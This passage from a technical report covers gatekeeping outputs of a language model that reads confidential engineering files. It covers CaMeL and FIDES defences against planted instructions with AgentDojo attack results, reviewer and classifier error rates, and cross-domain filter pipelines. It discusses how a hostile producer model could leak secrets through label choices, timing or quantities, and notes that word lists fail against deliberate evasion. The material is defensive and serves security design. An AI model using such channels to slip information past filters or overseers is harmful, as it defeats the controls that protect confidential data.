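The choice of label, however, does depend on the confidential documents, so like any refusal it can reveal something about them. If the agent asks which bench to run first and the gate holds the answer, something has probably happened on one of the benches. The firm could prevent this by always answering from Open documents, but that is clearance-based retrieval again. Because the firm's agent is always at the Open level, the firm gains little by searching for a suitable label. Siddiqui and colleagues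 see the main benefit where nobody yet knows how people will use the output, as with an email that recipients may later forward.

*GIF* (2026) aims to measure influence more finely. It slightly perturbs the model's numerical representation of each stretch of input and measures how far the distribution of possible outputs shifts. An operator could then require a release decision only when the measured influence is large. But if the operator releases the original answer because the measured influence is small, the protection depends on the measurement being right. The second run in Siddiqui and colleagues' procedure avoids that dependence for the text of the answer.

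### CaMeL and FIDES

Agents also take actions, such as calling a tool to send an email or place an order. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, put label checks in ordinary code between the model and its tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both to the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. That pattern keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context. A second model, which has no tools, reads the data instead.

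Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a Python program to carry out the request.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores whatever the tools return in variables, which the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program needs to make sense of a text, for example to summarise it, it passes the text to the quarantined model.
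4. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. The policy might forbid an email that draws on private data if the recipient may not read that data.

An instruction planted in a supplier's email can therefore distort a summary or affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step to the program.

FIDES plans one step at a time, so it can react to what it finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* sets out the mechanism:

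1. Every piece of data has a confidentiality label and an integrity label.
2. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation, the software puts the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Other data stays visible.
3. The model can pass the name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents with their label.
4. If the model needs to know something about the contents, a quarantined model can answer in a restricted format. The planning model can also open the variable itself, which raises the label of the conversation.
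5. Before a tool call, the software can check that trusted data led to the call and that everyone who will receive the data may read it.

The second step helps against label creep. In the earlier example, the failure report could go into a variable, and the conversation would keep its Open label unless the model read the variable.

#### Results on injected instructions

The FIDES researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, where attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the model and no label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks made a large difference to how many tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

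| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent when both had to pass the checks. With o1, a stronger model at the time, the reported advantage was 16 per cent, so newer models may lose fewer tasks to the checks. The perfect security score should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, while a firm has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

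*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks while task performance stays comparable. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection does not hold in general when several CaMeL agents work together, because data that one agent treats as untrusted can reach the next agent as part of its instructions. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 per cent with the extension. The extension reduced task completion, though only modestly for the strongest models.

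The researchers also built an attack that works against individually protected agents, which makes the 0.2 per cent figure less reassuring. The firm has the same kind of boundary between its producer and its purchasing agent. If the agent reads the producer's answers as instructions, it will give anything inserted into them through a supplier's email the producer's authority.

#### Results on secrecy

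There is much less evidence that these designs keep secrets. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all policies on data, so their figures measure only whether an attacker can change what the agents do. The FIDES tests checked who would receive the data, but they hid data from the planning model only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. Neither set of figures measures how much an outsider could learn about a secret from an agent's permitted actions.

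Explicit secrecy, the formal guarantee of FIDES, leaves indirect flows open. Suppose the firm keeps a standard Open form that orders replacement seals, and the producer sends it whenever a bench fails. The form contains nothing confidential, so it can pass a check on its contents, but anyone who knows the routine learns of the failure when it arrives. *SPA* closes this gap by adding the label of the deciding condition to the label of the action:

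$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}(s) = pc \sqcup \bigsqcup_{j} \lambda(x_j)$$

The values $x_j$ are the inputs to step $s$, and $pc$ is the label of the conditions that led the program to that step. The failure is Confidential, so sending the form is Confidential too, and the verifier rejects it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a small formal language for agent programs, also tracks these conditions and has a proof of a probabilistic form of noninterference. The proof does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. The stricter rule protects the secret, but it also blocks an order the firm may have wanted to send.

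These guarantees also depend on the code that enforces them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that strong guarantees about information flow are difficult even with the restricted Python in CaMeL's plans, because it has features such as exceptions, which can change which code runs next. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

### The decisions that remain

| Design | Can cross without a downgrading decision | Still needs a decision |
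|---|---|---|
| Separate instances, or retrieval by clearance | Answers from Open data and Open weights | Any answer that uses a confidential file |
| Model fine-tuned on confidential files, with or without capability gating | Nothing, on present evidence | Every answer |
| Plain label tracking | Answers from before the first confidential document enters the context | Every later answer, including harmless ones |
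| Permissive propagation | Answers that the model has rewritten from Open documents | Answers that need the confidential files, and the bit that the choice of label reveals |
| CaMeL or FIDES with secrecy policies | Tool calls whose contents the recipient may read | Anything derived from a confidential value, and actions whose timing or choice depends on one |

FIDES can treat yes/no values more leniently, but someone still has to decide beforehand which one-bit exceptions are harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes authorising such exceptions securely as a longstanding challenge. It suggests human approval as one aid, but warns elsewhere that people may misunderstand the prompts they approve.

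The firm's queue is shorter because thread sizes, unit conversions and public delivery times can come from the office instance without passing through the gate. An output such as "Run bench 3 before bench 1" still has to pass through it.

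## How accurate human reviewers and automated classifiers are

Someone at the firm has to approve the message "Run bench 3 before bench 1" before the agent may read it. Suppose the reviewer is a test engineer who knows what failed on bench 1. A gate that makes mistakes could still fairly replace her if it made no more of them than she does, and no worse ones. The firm therefore needs to know how often she makes a false release or a false hold. Many official rules require a reviewer, but measurements of reviewers' accuracy are harder to find.

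### What the official rules require

In the United States, human review is officially a supplement to filters under control AC-4(9) of NIST SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(9) Human Reviews*). Organisations define filters wherever an automated decision is possible. Where a fully automated decision is not possible, a person may review the item "in lieu of or as a complement to" the filters. Each organisation specifies which flows need human review and what conditions trigger it.

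STIG Viewer's *Application Layer Gateway Security Requirements Guide* (2024), which lists US Defense Department requirements, gives more detail on gateways in a cross-domain solution. The reviewer must see the item in its native form, as the program that created it would display it. The gateway must wait for her response before it acts, and her approval cannot bypass any other filter. The stated reason for human review is that filters err in both directions in marginal cases. The ban on bypassing filters is sensible, because the normal view of a document can hide things that software finds easily, such as deleted text in a file's edit history. It is less clear what "native form" means for the firm's agent, whose task plans may be structured files that nobody would normally open.

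The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) require a "trustworthy source" to review, authorise and digitally sign all data before it leaves a Secret or Top Secret system. The September 2026 edition limits trustworthy sources to "people and systems" that the chief information security officer has verified and authorised. The June wording was "people and services" (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). An automated system could therefore approve exports if the officer had verified and authorised it.

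*Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), a section of the security manual of New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), requires designated personnel, called trusted sources, to authorise all data that leaves a security domain. It also forbids gateways that let data flow directly from a Confidential network to an unclassified one. A New Zealand agency with the firm's two networks therefore could not connect them directly, whoever reviewed the answers.

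None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for the reviewer. They specify who may approve an export, and the Australian rules also make people accountable for the transfers they perform. A digital signature shows who approved an answer, but it is not evidence that the approval was correct.

### People and filters on the same messages

In *Genoa TIE, Advanced Boundary Controller Experiment*, Monteith (2001) tested automated guards for Project Genoa, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme to help national leaders deal with international crises early. The guards screened packages of information that users in one protected part of the system requested from another. One filter was syntactic, working on the form of the text, and the other used natural language processing to get closer to the meaning.

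Manual review was more accurate than either filter. But both filters caught violations of the release policy that the human reviewers missed, and layering the two filters worked better than using either alone. Adding a filter can therefore help catch violations that a good reviewer would miss, even if the filter is less accurate overall.

The result also suggests that manual review is a poor answer key for measuring filters. If the experimenters had used it, every violation that only a filter caught would have counted as a false hold, and the reviewers would have scored perfectly by definition.

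Two imperfect checkers can give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose that in one batch the firm's engineer finds $a$ forbidden answers, a filter finds $b$, and $m$ answers are on both lists. Let $N$ be the unknown total. If the two miss things independently, the filter should catch the same share of all forbidden answers as it does of those that the engineer found, so $b/N \approx m/a$ and

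$$N \approx \frac{ab}{m}$$

Suppose a reviewer finds 18 answers that leak secrets, the filter finds 12, and 9 are on both lists. If the two detect leaks independently, the estimated total is 24. Together they found 21, so about three got past both, and the reviewer missed about six, or a quarter. Independence is doubtful, because an answer that only implies a secret is hard for both to catch, so the true total is probably higher.

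Monteith also helped write the technical report on a related DARPA test, which Liddy (2001) summarises in *Information Security and Sharing*. Her group ran 112 messages with attachments through a commercial keyword filter and through DataShield, a filter that used natural language processing. Recall, the share of forbidden messages that a filter stopped, was 38 per cent for the keyword filter and 99 per cent for DataShield. Precision, the share of stopped messages that were forbidden, was 70 per cent for the keyword filter and 96 per cent for DataShield.

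The 96 per cent figure means that 4 per cent of the messages DataShield stopped were releasable. Liddy takes it to mean that DataShield stopped only 4 per cent of all the releasable messages, but that share could be much higher. If 80 of the 112 messages were forbidden, DataShield wrongly stopped about 3 of the other 32, a false-hold rate of about 10 per cent.

Trained people took 560 seconds on average, about 57 times as long as DataShield's 9.75 seconds. Liddy describes human monitors as effective but gives no error rate for them. The sample was small, and her article recommends the type of product that was faster.

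### Classifiers trained on old secrets

Declassified archives provide larger samples because many of the documents still carry their original markings. In *Security classification using automated learning (SCALE)*, Brown and Charlebois (2010), of Canada's defence research agency, used abstracts of 686 US foreign-policy documents about Afghanistan, China and the Philippines. Half had originally been Unclassified and half Confidential or higher. The researchers reduced each abstract to a list of words, giving more weight to words that were frequent in that abstract but rare elsewhere. They then trained three standard algorithms on nine-tenths of a collection and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this with a different tenth each time until every document had been tested.

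In the baseline experiment, the algorithms predicted the original marking correctly for 74 to 82 per cent of documents, where guessing would score 50. The errors of one of them, Naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent, were as follows:

| Collection | Classified documents passed as Unclassified (false releases) | Unclassified documents marked as classified (false holds) |
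|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| China | 17.0% | 17.6% |
| Philippines | 6.9% | 35.1% |

The algorithm released the fewest secrets from the Philippines collection, but it also held more than a third of the harmless documents. An operator can adjust this balance, so a single accuracy figure is of little use for judging a gate. When the program could decline to label difficult documents, its accuracy on the documents it did label rose above 90 per cent.

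For the Afghanistan collection, the word that best separated classified from unclassified documents was "refugee", which suggests that the program was learning which subjects tended to be secret. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) found similar patterns in nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s, where cables about international negotiations, military operations and high-level communications were more likely to be classified. A document's subject is evidence of secrecy, but it can't distinguish a published statistic about a refugee camp from the name of an informant there. Brown and Charlebois found that their classifier was highly sensitive to a document's topic and to changes in security policy. A filter that the firm trained on last year's valve project might be poor at detecting what is secret about this year's pump.

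In *Devil in the details*, NATO researchers Richter and Wrona later reached about the same accuracy with a much larger archive of over 30,000 declassified NATO documents, originally marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. They drew equal numbers from each level, trained on 70 per cent of the sample and tested on the rest. Their best model, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was right nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The test did not include unclassified documents, so it measured how well a program can tell one level of secrecy from another, but not how well it can tell whether a document can leave the classified network altogether.

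Oddly, accuracy fell to about 70 per cent when they cleaned up the errors that scanning had left in the text. They suspect that the cleaning damaged useful keywords. The model may instead have been relying on the scanning errors, which might differ between groups of documents and would not help it classify new ones.

Richter and Wrona also scored errors by direction and size. If a program marks a Top Secret document Confidential, which is two levels too low, the error counts twice as much as an error of one level. They totaled the low and high errors separately, because marking a document too low can leak a secret, while marking it too high is mostly an inconvenience. They describe the equal steps between levels as arbitrary and leave subject experts to judge how serious each error really is. The firm would need the same kind of score to compare its engineer with a gate, since releasing the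 identity of the failed prototype is much worse than releasing a delivery date.

They did not propose to replace reviewers. They considered that unfeasible at the time, because of the limited accuracy and NATO's accreditation requirements.

Results with email can be much better. Yerazunis, Kato and colleagues (2010), in *Keeping the Good Stuff In*, adapted a spam filter to stop confidential messages from leaving an organisation and tested it on more than 10,000 Japanese emails that people had sorted by hand. The programmers could not read Japanese, but a combination of several filters caught over 99.9 per cent of the confidential emails and wrongly flagged fewer than 6 per cent of the others. The gap between studies is probably due more to the documents than to the algorithms. If most confidential emails concern a few named projects, for instance, word statistics will find nearly all of them.

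The email filter was meant to prevent accidents, and none of the writers was trying to get past it. The officials who wrote the documents in the archive studies were writing for their colleagues and weren't trying to evade detection either. These error rates therefore apply to a careless producer, and a producer that tried to defeat the filter could get past it much more often.

The archive programs relied on word statistics, whereas a current language model processes each sentence in context, so 80 per cent is probably a poor guide to what a filter can do now. In a test on a related task, lawyers gave Relativity's aiR for Review, a commercial tool that uses generative AI, 1,600 documents from an earlier legal matter and compared its decisions with those of human reviewers. It reached 89 per cent recall on relevance. But a reviewer can usually judge relevance to a case from the document itself,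 while whether an answer is secret often depends on what outsiders already know.

### The State Department's cables

The US State Department regularly uses a classifier on decades-old classified records. By executive order, permanently valuable classified records become public after 25 years unless a review finds grounds for an exemption. The U.S. Department of State (2024) considered manual review unsustainable because the number of cables was growing. It trained a model on reviewers' past decisions to declassify or exempt cables from 1995 to 1997.

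Government Executive (2023) reported that, on more than 78,000 cables from 1997, the model agreed with human reviewers about 96 per cent of the time and reduced the manual work by up to 63 per cent. The department then used it on the 1998 cables. People still read the cables that the model sets aside for manual review, along with a random sample of those it marks for release or exemption. The official who presented the figures said the technology "does not replace human reviewers".

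Other reports give slightly higher figures. Federal News Network reported that an official said the model was 97 per cent as accurate as people, and that some of the remaining 3 per cent were problems with the data rather than review decisions. The National Security Archive's *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (2023) quotes a range of 97 to 99 per cent.

All of these are rates of agreement, which depend heavily on how often the reviewers exempt a cable. If they declassified 95 of every 100, a program that declassified everything would agree with them 95 per cent of the time and protect nothing. Cohen's kappa, which Richter and Wrona used alongside accuracy, corrects for this:

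$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side chooses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose the model and the reviewers both declassify 95 per cent of cables. Chance agreement is then $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, so an observed agreement of 96 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.58. If both declassify half, the same 96 per cent gives 0.92. The 96 per cent figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of cables the reviewers exempted.

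If the rate applies to all 78,000 cables, the model and the reviewers disagreed on about 3,100. The direction of those disagreements also matters. Where the model marked for release a cable that a reviewer had exempted, the reviewer may have been overcautious, or the release might have named a living source.

The programme's staff knew that a model trained on earlier decisions has limits. The American Historical Association describes how both the history behind the 1998 cables and the security concerns of 2023 differed from what the model had learned. The firm's case is harder still because the producer writes about a failure that happened this week, while the department works on 25-year-old documents that the law releases by default.

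### Disagreement between reviewers

Nearly all of these tests measured programs against human judgements, which are themselves unreliable. Brown and Charlebois describe marking documents as partly subjective because it depends on the official's knowledge and training. They cite testimony to the US Congress that about half of military-related government documents were overclassified. But they had to assume that the markings in their sample were correct, as did Richter and Wrona.

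Errors in the answer key distort the score. Suppose each document is either secret or not, a classifier is right with probability $a$, and the key is wrong with probability $e$. The two match when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If one marking in ten is wrong, a perfect classifier would score 90 per cent, and one that scored 80 per cent would actually be right 87.5 per cent of the time. This correction raises the archive programs' estimated accuracy, but probably by too much. The programs were trained on the same officials' markings, so they are likely to have copied some of the officials' mistakes, which the test then counted as correct answers.

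The firm can measure this problem before it buys any filter. Two engineers could judge the same few hundred answers without seeing each other's decisions, and kappa would measure how far they agree beyond chance. If they often disagree about whether the order of the benches gives anything away, the release rule may be at fault rather than either engineer. No filter can match both engineers where they disagree, and a third person would have to settle those cases before the decisions could serve as an answer key.

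### Rare secrets and tired reviewers

Secrets were common in the archive tests. Half of the US documents and all of the NATO documents that Brown and Charlebois used had originally been classified. The firm's producer, by contrast, mostly writes about valve orders and delivery dates, so perhaps one answer in a hundred breaks the rule.

Experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Attention also tends to fall during long, monotonous sessions. Reading prose differs from scanning images, but a reviewer who has approved ninety harmless answers in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. A short test with many planted secrets would probably understate her error rate in regular work.

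If a filter sent the engineer only suspicious answers, most of what she read would still be harmless. Suppose the filter had the Naive Bayes error rates for the Afghanistan collection and checked 1,000 of the firm's answers, 10 of them forbidden. It would hold about 9 of the forbidden answers and about 248 harmless ones. About one in every 29 answers she read would then contain a real secret, compared with one in a hundred without the filter, but that is still rare enough that she could start treating the filter's warnings as noise.

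### Deference to the machine

Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking, especially when those suggestions are usually right. The State Department's figures for 1997 should be free of this bias, because people had reviewed those cables before the model existed. Later checks are less independent if reviewers can see the model's decisions, and agreement may then rise because reviewers have stopped questioning them.

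Richter and Wrona had in mind NATO's planned Information Clearing House, where people would review documents moving between security domains. A classifier would suggest a marking for each document, with a confidence level. Staff would concentrate on the low-confidence cases and review the others only as far as auditing and security control required. This saves the most time if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. The risk is that documents the classifier marks wrongly with high confidence would get the least human attention.

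Reichherzer, Lokanathan and Ram (2012), in *A Case-based Approach to Content Analysis in Cross-Domain Information Sharing*, built a tool that highlights sensitive sentences for a review officer and learns from her corrections. They tested it on film descriptions, using categories such as nudity and drug use in place of secrets, and it mislabelled 30.5 to 33.1 per cent of the cases. The tool would gradually improve if the officer corrected every mistake, but any mistakes she let through would be treated as confirmed and repeated.

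The researchers call the officer's work "Reliable Human Review" and describe it as a significant bottleneck, but they evaluated only the tool. The firm should also test its engineer. She could judge a random sample of answers before seeing the filter's decisions, and the firm should compare her with the filter on that sample alone.

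## Building the filter pipeline

Guard designers expect every check to fail sometimes, so they put several in a row and design the guard so that nothing can reach the low side without passing all of them. Work on guards began in the late 1970s, when a person still did the main check.

### From reviewers to message guards

The US Navy and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, funded the ACCAT Guard. Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, lists its task as sanitising and filtering what passed between high- and low-security databases. Human reviewers read the traffic going from high to low, removed what was too sensitive and released the rest, while the computer made sure that no traffic bypassed them.

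For that job, the ACCAT Guard relied on KSOS, a Unix-like system built on a security kernel, the small part of an operating system that serves as its reference monitor. The designers of KSOS hoped it would run at about half the speed of ordinary Unix, but Landwehr reports that it was much slower. A guard does only one narrow job, though, so it doesn't need a general-purpose operating system. The LSI Guard, begun in 1980, ran its trusted programs directly on the hardware and needed a single operator. NASA was also planning the RAP Guard, which would have had no operator.

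Later guards did release messages automatically. Radiant Mercury, developed by Lockheed Martin and used mainly by the US Navy, downgrades formatted messages as they move from more classified networks to less classified ones. *A User Friendly Guard with Mobile Post-Release Access Control Policy* (Williams, Fayad and colleagues, 2003) describes two other US military guards, ISSE and C2G, whose rules also work on structured messages.

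Fixed formats made this acceptable because they let people make the difficult decisions in advance. Suppose a message reports a ship's position, with separate fields for the ship's name, latitude and longitude, the time, and the sensor that found it. An officer can decide once that the guard will delete the sensor field, round the position to the nearest degree and pass the rest. The guard can then apply that decision to every report without interpreting any prose, because the reports contain only these fields.

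Fixed formats also keep the code short enough to inspect. Administrators of ISSE and C2G write rules in Felt, a language for describing the structure of a message and the tests that each part must pass. A translator turns the rules into C code, which the administrators inspect and certify before they use it. The weak point is that the people who know what is secret usually can't write Felt, so they have to explain their rules to administrators who can.

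Williams and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy rule that replaces the words "cat" and "dog" with "censored". The rule takes three short lines in the simpler language they propose and dozens in Felt. Their sample Felt code also doesn't quite follow the rule. It replaces the whole line in which a word occurs, and it matches the letters even inside other words, so a line containing "education" would be replaced too. This mistake would cause only false holds, but a similar mistake in the other direction would cause false releases.

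*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* recommends reserving one field in a formatted message for its classification, which the guard compares with what the destination may handle. This common check catches a message sent to the wrong network, but it is weaker than it looks, because at the firm the guard would be relying on a label that the producer wrote.

### Raise the Bar and the NIST controls

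The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets requirements for cross-domain solutions through a programme called Raise the Bar. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes the programme as a strategy for designing, assessing and using all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information or that companies sell for export. Green Hills Software, which sells an operating system for such devices, dates the first version to 2018. According to a Defense Department briefing, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), the agency revises the requirements every year to address new threats and newly found weaknesses.

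NSA distributes the detailed documents through government networks, but vendors describe the main principles publicly. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* lists them under the acronym RAIN. Applied to the firm's gate, they mean:

- Redundant: if one filter fails, another still checks the item.
- Always invoked: the filters check every item, including the thousandth order form from a source that has never sent a bad one.
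- Independent: the second filter does not share the first one's faults.
- Non-bypassable: nothing can go around the filters, whether through software, cabling or a door left unlocked.

Several enhancements to AC-4, the NIST control that also covers human review, turn these principles into requirements. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* notes that ordinary commercial products generally lack these capabilities.

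| Enhancement | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4(14) | Fully enumerated formats | Content that nobody anticipated |
| AC-4(27) | Redundant, independent filters for each data type | A bug in one filter |
| AC-4(28) | Filters in a single line | An item that skips a filter |
| AC-4(29) | An orchestration engine that checks order and completion | A crash that looks like a pass |
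| AC-4(30) | Several separate processes | One failure that disables all filtering |
| AC-4(32) | A simple transfer process that does no filtering | Complex code in the part that moves items onward |

The first of these makes the rest manageable. According to myctrl.tools' *AC-4(14) Security Or Privacy Policy Filter Constraints*, such filters may restrict file sizes, field lengths and character sets, and check the item against a schema, a formal description of the permitted structure.

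For AC-4(27), csc-esa, an online copy of the NIST catalogue, defines independent filters as ones with different code and different supporting libraries. Two filters for JPEG images, for example, would use JPEG libraries from different vendors. If one filter misses a share $p_1$ of forbidden items, the other misses $p_2$, and their errors are unrelated, then both miss only

$$p_1 p_2$$

Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of forbidden items would together miss 1 per cent if they failed independently. But either filter can stop an item, so if each wrongly holds 5 per cent of permitted items, the pair would hold nearly 10 per cent. The filters may also fail together. If both enforce the same schema and the schema permits something it shouldn't, both will pass it, however different their code. Independent implementations therefore protect against bugs in the filters but do little about mistakes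 in the release rule.

AC-4(28) puts the filters in a line, where each filter's only input is the output of the one before it. If a filter doesn't run, the next one has nothing to pass on. The operating system's access controls enforce the order. Sending copies of an item to several filters at once and combining their verdicts would be faster, but csc-esa warns that parallel designs for a single type of data tend to create ways for an item to bypass a filter, or for a filter never to run.

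The last two rows concern the programs around the filters. csc-esa's *AC-4(30)* says that separate processes avoid a single point of failure. The transfer process in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(32) Process Requirements For Information Transfer* checks the records showing that an item has completed filtering, then moves the item to the next pipeline. It never examines the content, so it can be simple enough to verify thoroughly.

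### Reducing what the firm has to trust

If the firm ran all its filters on an ordinary server, it would have to trust the server's whole operating system, because a fault anywhere in it might let the producer's file reach the outgoing link unfiltered. *vCDS*, by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, uses the standard term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software that enforces the security policy. Anything outside the base can misbehave without breaking the policy, so guard designers try to keep the base small.

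A separation kernel helps because each isolated part of the machine, called a partition, behaves like a separate computer. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) gives the property that its designers must prove: information has no channels between partitions other than those explicitly provided. The firm could give each filter its own partition and allow only these influences, in the notation of noninterference:

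$$H \leadsto \text{parser} \leadsto \text{schema check} \leadsto \text{rebuild} \leadsto \cdots \leadsto \text{transfer} \leadsto L$$

Even if a hostile file took control of the parser, the parser could send output only to the schema check, so the firm no longer has to rely on the parser not to use the outgoing link.

Multiple Independent Levels of Security (MILS) is an architecture built on this idea. Trusted and untrusted components run side by side, separated by a kernel or by hardware, and evaluators examine each trusted component as strictly as its job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate also uses the name for the simpler practice of running a separate network for each classification.

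Green Hills Software says that its separation kernel runs inside a small guard that Collins Aerospace built for a US Navy training system, and that the guard met the Raise the Bar requirements. *Reasoning About Information Flow Security of Separation Kernels with Channel-based Communication* (2015) reports that certification at the highest levels always involves a formal proof about information flow. It also warns that the messaging between partitions can leak information if developers design it badly.

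Daughety and colleagues designed their own system on seL4, a small kernel with several formally verified properties, and describe it as the first cross-domain solution to use a formally verified base. Other certified kernels also needed formal proofs, so this claim probably depends on how much of the software the proofs cover. A proof about the kernel doesn't show that the firm wrote the right schema.

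A data diode lets data through in one direction only. When it points from the isolated network to the office network, it prevents anyone on the office network from attacking the gate through that link. It doesn't limit what data leaves the isolated network. The agent's questions need a separate path into the isolated network, with its own diode and filters.

Diodes also block the replies that ordinary network connections need, so the gate has to end the connection on one side and start a one-way transmission on the other. The sender then can't learn through the link whether the order arrived. A diode sandwich places an intermediate zone between two diodes. If the firm put its filters there, the producer could send files in but receive nothing back.

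Checks can also run in hardware. In *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, Cliche, Brock and colleagues use a programmable chip to check whether messages follow JSON, a common text format for structured data. Their tools turn a formal grammar into a circuit that malicious software on the main processor cannot alter or bypass. The researchers report throughput up to seven times that of ordinary network software for short messages and up to four times for longer ones. Adam adds that hardware can greatly reduce the long-term cost of maintaining a cross-domain solution in a weapon system.

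| Measure | What the firm no longer has to trust | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Separation kernel | Each filter to stay within its own job | The kernel, its configuration and the processor |
| Downward data diode | Software to block traffic coming up that link | Every decision about what goes down |
| Hardware validation | The main processor's software to check the format | The grammar, the design tools and the chip |
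| Simple transfer process | Complex filters to handle the outgoing link | The transfer process and the records it checks |

### A valve order in the pipeline

The firm's rule allows one number to cross after each Friday's stock count, a multiple of ten from 0 to 200. Suppose the producer fills in the order form and sends this file:

```
{"label": "Open", "form": "valve-order", "part": "SV-25", "quantity": 40,
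 "remark": "Urgent, bench 1 seal failed at 38 bar"}
```

The firm's pipeline has seven stages:

1. The parser reads the file and turns it into a list of named values.
2. The schema check requires exactly four fields: the label Open, the form name, the part number SV-25 and a permitted quantity.
3. The rebuilding program discards the producer's file and writes a new one from the values, always with the same order and spacing. A second schema check, written by another supplier, then examines the new file.
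4. A search program looks for forbidden terms, such as the names of prototypes.
5. The approval program compares the quantity with the figure that the stock program sent it directly. It also checks the day, the recipient and whether an order has already gone out that week.
6. A signing program adds a digital signature to the exact file that the approval program accepted.
7. The transfer program checks the signature and the record of completed stages, then sends the file through the diode.

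The second stage stops the file above because of the remark. The gate could delete the remark and send the rest, but holding the form is safer. A producer that adds confidential remarks to order forms is malfunctioning, and staff should find out why. In this example, the producer then sends the form without the remark.

| Stage | Fault it catches | Fault it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | A damaged file, or one in the wrong format | A well-formed file that contains a secret |
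| Schema check | An extra field, or a quantity of 43 | A permitted quantity that is wrong |
| Rebuild | Anything in the original file apart from the four values | Anything in the values themselves |
| Term search | A prototype's name that someone put in the schema by mistake | A secret that is not on the list |
| Approval | A quantity that differs from the stock program's, or a second order | A mistake in the stock program or its formula |
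| Signature | A change to the file after approval | A mistake that the approval program accepted |
| Transfer | A file that skipped a stage | Any file with a valid signature and a full record |

The parser is the most exposed stage because it handles the producer's file before anything else checks it. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* recommends resetting components that handle complex data after every session, so that a file that corrupts one can't affect later files. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025) suggests limiting the memory, disk space and processing time a filter can use to unpack archives. If an archive exceeds a limit, the filter stops, blocks the content and alerts an administrator. The firm could apply similar limits to its parser.

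Rebuilding probably limits a hostile producer the most. GCSB considers conversion, such as turning a Word document into a PDF, more secure than sanitisation, which removes dangerous parts and leaves the rest of the file intact. However, it expects conversion to bring little benefit for formats such as XML. Writing a new file from a few checked values goes further than either, because no part of the original file survives. After the third stage, the producer can influence the contents only by choosing among 21 possible quantities, which can carry at most $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits.

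The term search, by contrast, should rarely find anything on a fixed form, because the schema already lists every permitted value. If it finds a forbidden term, either the schema contains a mistake or an earlier stage has failed, so the search is useful mainly for detecting those errors.

The signature matters because the file still has to move after approval. GCSB requires agencies with classified systems to validate the signature on any signed data before exporting it, citing the danger that sensitive information could be added or substituted. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* also says the approval process should verify that an item passed through the filters, for instance by checking for the orchestration software's signature.

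The approval stage removes even the 4.4 bits, since only the stock program's figure can pass. But the stock program could fill in this form itself, so the pipeline gives its strongest guarantee for the output for which the firm least needs a language model.

### The same pipeline with free prose

Suppose the producer sends a message instead: "Run bench 3 before bench 1. The supplier's visit can wait until the new seals arrive." The firm wants this sort of advice from its producer, and most of the stages that examine content are much less effective against it.

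The parser can confirm that the file contains valid text. The schema can limit the length and the permitted characters, but a limit of 500 characters from a set of 64 still leaves $64^{500} = 2^{3000}$ possible messages, compared with 21 order forms. Most of those messages are gibberish, but the schema check can't identify which ones.

Rebuilding a file is still useful because it removes formatting, comments and metadata. But it keeps the same words in the same order, so anything the words reveal or conceal passes through.

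The term search changes from an alarm into the main automatic check on meaning. The keyword filter in Liddy's DARPA test did this badly. The message about the benches might contain no listed term, and *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* warns that word lists alone will not stop deliberate attempts to get data out.

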